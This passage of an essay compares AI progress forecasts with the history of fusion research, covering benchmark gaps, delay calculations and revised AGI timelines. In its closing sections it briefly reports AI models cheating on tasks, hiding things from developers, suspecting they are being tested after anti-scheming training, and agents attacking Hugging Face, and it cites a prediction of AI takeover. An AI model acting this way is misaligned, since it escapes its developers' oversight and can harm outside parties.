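Test scores can also differ widely from results on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. He finds that the models succeeded four times out of five on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Forecasts based on benchmark scores gave task lengths 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. The closest fusion parallel is JET's equivalent breakeven, which overstated the real Q by less than a factor of two.

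Other researchers dispute the size of the gap. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon for randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies is only a half to a third of the horizon on METR's tests, with no sign that the difference is growing quickly. It also reports that on software tasks whose results are easy to check, models can handle jobs about 20 times longer than METR's tests suggest, though Redwood had expected a factor of 4. The same model can therefore look far ahead of the trend or far behind it, depending on the tasks.

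In fusion, fixing one problem exposed another several times. Better vacuums exposed new problems in mirror machines, and H-mode exposed new ones at the plasma's edge. AI has fewer clear examples. The best is probably OpenAI's o3, where training the model not to break rules secretly also left it more likely to suspect it was being tested.

### An illustrative calculation of delay

The biggest difference between the fields is how long researchers wait before they can try again. Astral Codex Ten lists ten medium-sized tokamaks that started between 1975 and 2020, five years apart on average. None started between 1986 and 2002, and none was a large step up from JET. Anthropic finished three training runs between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

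A simple formula shows how much this matters:

expected delay = number of scale steps × chance of a hidden obstacle at each × time to overcome it

The inputs below are rough, and the results are illustrations, not forecasts. For fusion, I count three steps after JET: a machine with a burning plasma, a demonstration plant and a commercial plant.

 

About half of the new generations of fusion machine since 1951 ran into a hidden obstacle, so the chance for each new generation is about 0.5. Physicists took about 7 years to overcome the violent instabilities and 11 to overcome Bohm diffusion, an average of 9.

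For AI, suppose a company needs twelve more models, one every three months for three years. Nobody has a good count of how often new models run into hidden obstacles, so the chance stays at 0.5. Overcoming one takes three months, since published accounts of training failures describe no delay longer than a few months. The last row assumes that only more computing can solve the problem. The steps are then three tenfold increases in computing, and each obstacle adds 2.5 years, which is Epoch AI's estimate for a very large data centre.

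| | Scale steps | Chance of an obstacle at each | Time to overcome one | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | 3 | 0.5 | 9 years | 13.5 years |
| AI, if a new model solves the problem | 12 | 0.5 | 3 months | 18 months |
| AI, if the remedy is a very large data centre | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 years | 3.75 years |

If fusion machines come ten years apart, three of them take 30 years, and the delay adds 45 per cent. The twelve AI models take three years, and the delay adds 50 per cent. Equally common obstacles therefore lengthen both schedules by a similar proportion, but they delay fusion by more than a decade and AI by a year and a half.

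The delay is also easier to predict in AI, because luck averages out over more steps. If the obstacles are independent, the AI delay usually falls between 13 and 23 months. The fusion delay usually falls between 6 and 21 years, with a one in eight chance of no delay.

The weakest input is the time to overcome an obstacle, because the averages include only problems that somebody solved. If L-mode counts as unsolved from 1984 until SPARC starts in 2027, the fusion average rises to about 20 years and the expected delay to about 30, although lack of money explains much of that gap. The AI figure of three months has the same bias, and it could be far too short if developers hit a problem that needed a new idea. The record of training failures doesn't provide a better estimate.

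### Earning money and predicting trouble

A tokamak with a Q of 0.64 produces nothing that anyone can sell, so each larger machine needed a government or an investor willing to pay for a distant result. AI developers, by contrast, can sell systems that are still far from their final goal. According to the AI Futures Project, the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index of capabilities. This income helps pay for the next model, so an AI developer that hits an obstacle is less likely to lose its funding while it looks for a solution.

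Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) describes weak results for AI agents that browse the web or shop for people, and much better results for agents that write code and do research. Coding and research help to build the next AI model, whereas electricity from a fusion plant would do little to improve the next plant's design.

Fusion researchers have had better theory than AI developers. Theorists predicted the current limit and the runaway avalanche, although they overestimated the trapped-ion waves and missed L-mode. AI developers have no comparable equations for how a larger model will behave, but they can run thousands of small experiments, as Wortsman and his colleagues did to forecast when a larger model's training would fail. Such experiments work best for failures that can also occur in small models.

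### AI forecasts that moved later and earlier

Forecast dates for fusion have mostly moved later, while those for AI have moved both ways, sometimes within a year. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in early 2025, treated AGI as plausible by 2027. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) reports that the group's new model of December 2025 delayed its forecast dates by about four years and put the arrival of an automated coder in May 2031. 一色 attributes the change to limits on electricity, data centres and chips that the older model had left out. According to Observer, the group judged in February 2026 that progress had run at about two-thirds of the pace in its scenario.

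The dates then moved earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had been late 2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028 because new models had done better on METR's tests than the group had expected. In August it moved to November 2027, while Eli Lifland's median was January 2030 and Brendan Halstead's was January 2029. Kokotajlo's forecast had moved about two years earlier in eight months, which is a negative slip by the definition used for fusion.

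METR's report on Anthropic in November had a larger effect. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues worked out in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of this happening by November. Unless developers deliberately slow down, they now all expect 2027 to bring a superhuman AI researcher, which they define as a system that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff.

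Other forecasters had made the same kind of mistake. After GPT-5 appeared, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the estimated chance of fully automated AI research before 2028. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute found in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that the median expert it surveyed was probably underestimating progress substantially.

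Forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, have moved in both directions. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that the site's median date for AGI moved from about 2070 to 2033 between 2020 and early 2026. The site's date for "weakly general AI", an easier goal, has moved later, and was August 2028 as of July 2026. Some individual predictions have slipped too. Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2025, and then by 2026.

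METR's report has affected forecasts much as the British measurements on T-3 did. In both cases outsiders checked a claim that many people had doubted, and forecasters moved their dates earlier. The T-3 result was correct, but the forecasts that followed did not allow for L-mode. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would slow Anthropic over the next 12 months, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR's view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work and that METR was not confident in the conclusion.

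Naam accepts that Anthropic has sped up, though he thinks much of the gain came from catching up with its rivals. He also questions how much of the speedup was due to AI. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The two findings may be compatible, because companies also spend on staff and experiments. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but thinks some forecasters are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half.

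A forecast of the remaining wait can stay the same for many years and still be correct. An atom of promethium-145 is always about 25 years from decaying, on average, however old it is. If fusion depended on a discovery that was equally likely in any year, a constant forecast of 25 years could be correct. But fusion forecasters described a series of machines to build, and finishing each one should have shortened the wait. AI forecasters also count steps towards a goal, and in 2026 their expected wait shrank by more than the time that passed.

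### Obstacles that delay and obstacles that endanger

When something goes wrong in a fusion plasma, the plasma usually cools and the reactions stop. IFP points out that a fusion machine cannot have the runaway reactions that can melt a fission reactor's core. The worst case in a tokamak is a disruption, which could damage ITER so badly that repairs would take years. The harm is mainly to the machine and its schedule, and the operators know about it at once.

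Unstable training in AI is similar to a plasma instability. The loss rises, and engineers stop the run or go back to a saved copy. Misbehaviour is different because the system keeps working. A model that cheats on a task still produces an answer, and a model that hides something from its developer can still be useful to customers. OpenAI did not trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents until a week after it had ended.

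Such an obstacle adds to the expected delay calculated above only if someone decides to stop. A short expected delay is therefore not reassuring on its own. It means developers can fix problems quickly, but also that a more capable system arrives soon after each fix, even if the fix did not address behaviour that nobody had noticed.

People would have to choose to delay AI, whereas physics imposed the delays in fusion. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher do what its developers intend. Paul Christiano, who had argued that researchers can learn a good deal from failures in weaker systems, also called for a pause in November 2026. Zvi reports Christiano's prediction that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. If Naam is right that models can reliably do only short tasks, there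 is much more time.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked the leading laboratories to slow down together. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and President Trump disagreed. Heninger's comparison is relevant because a company that believes it is in a race has a reason to continue when it finds a problem that does not stop its system from running.
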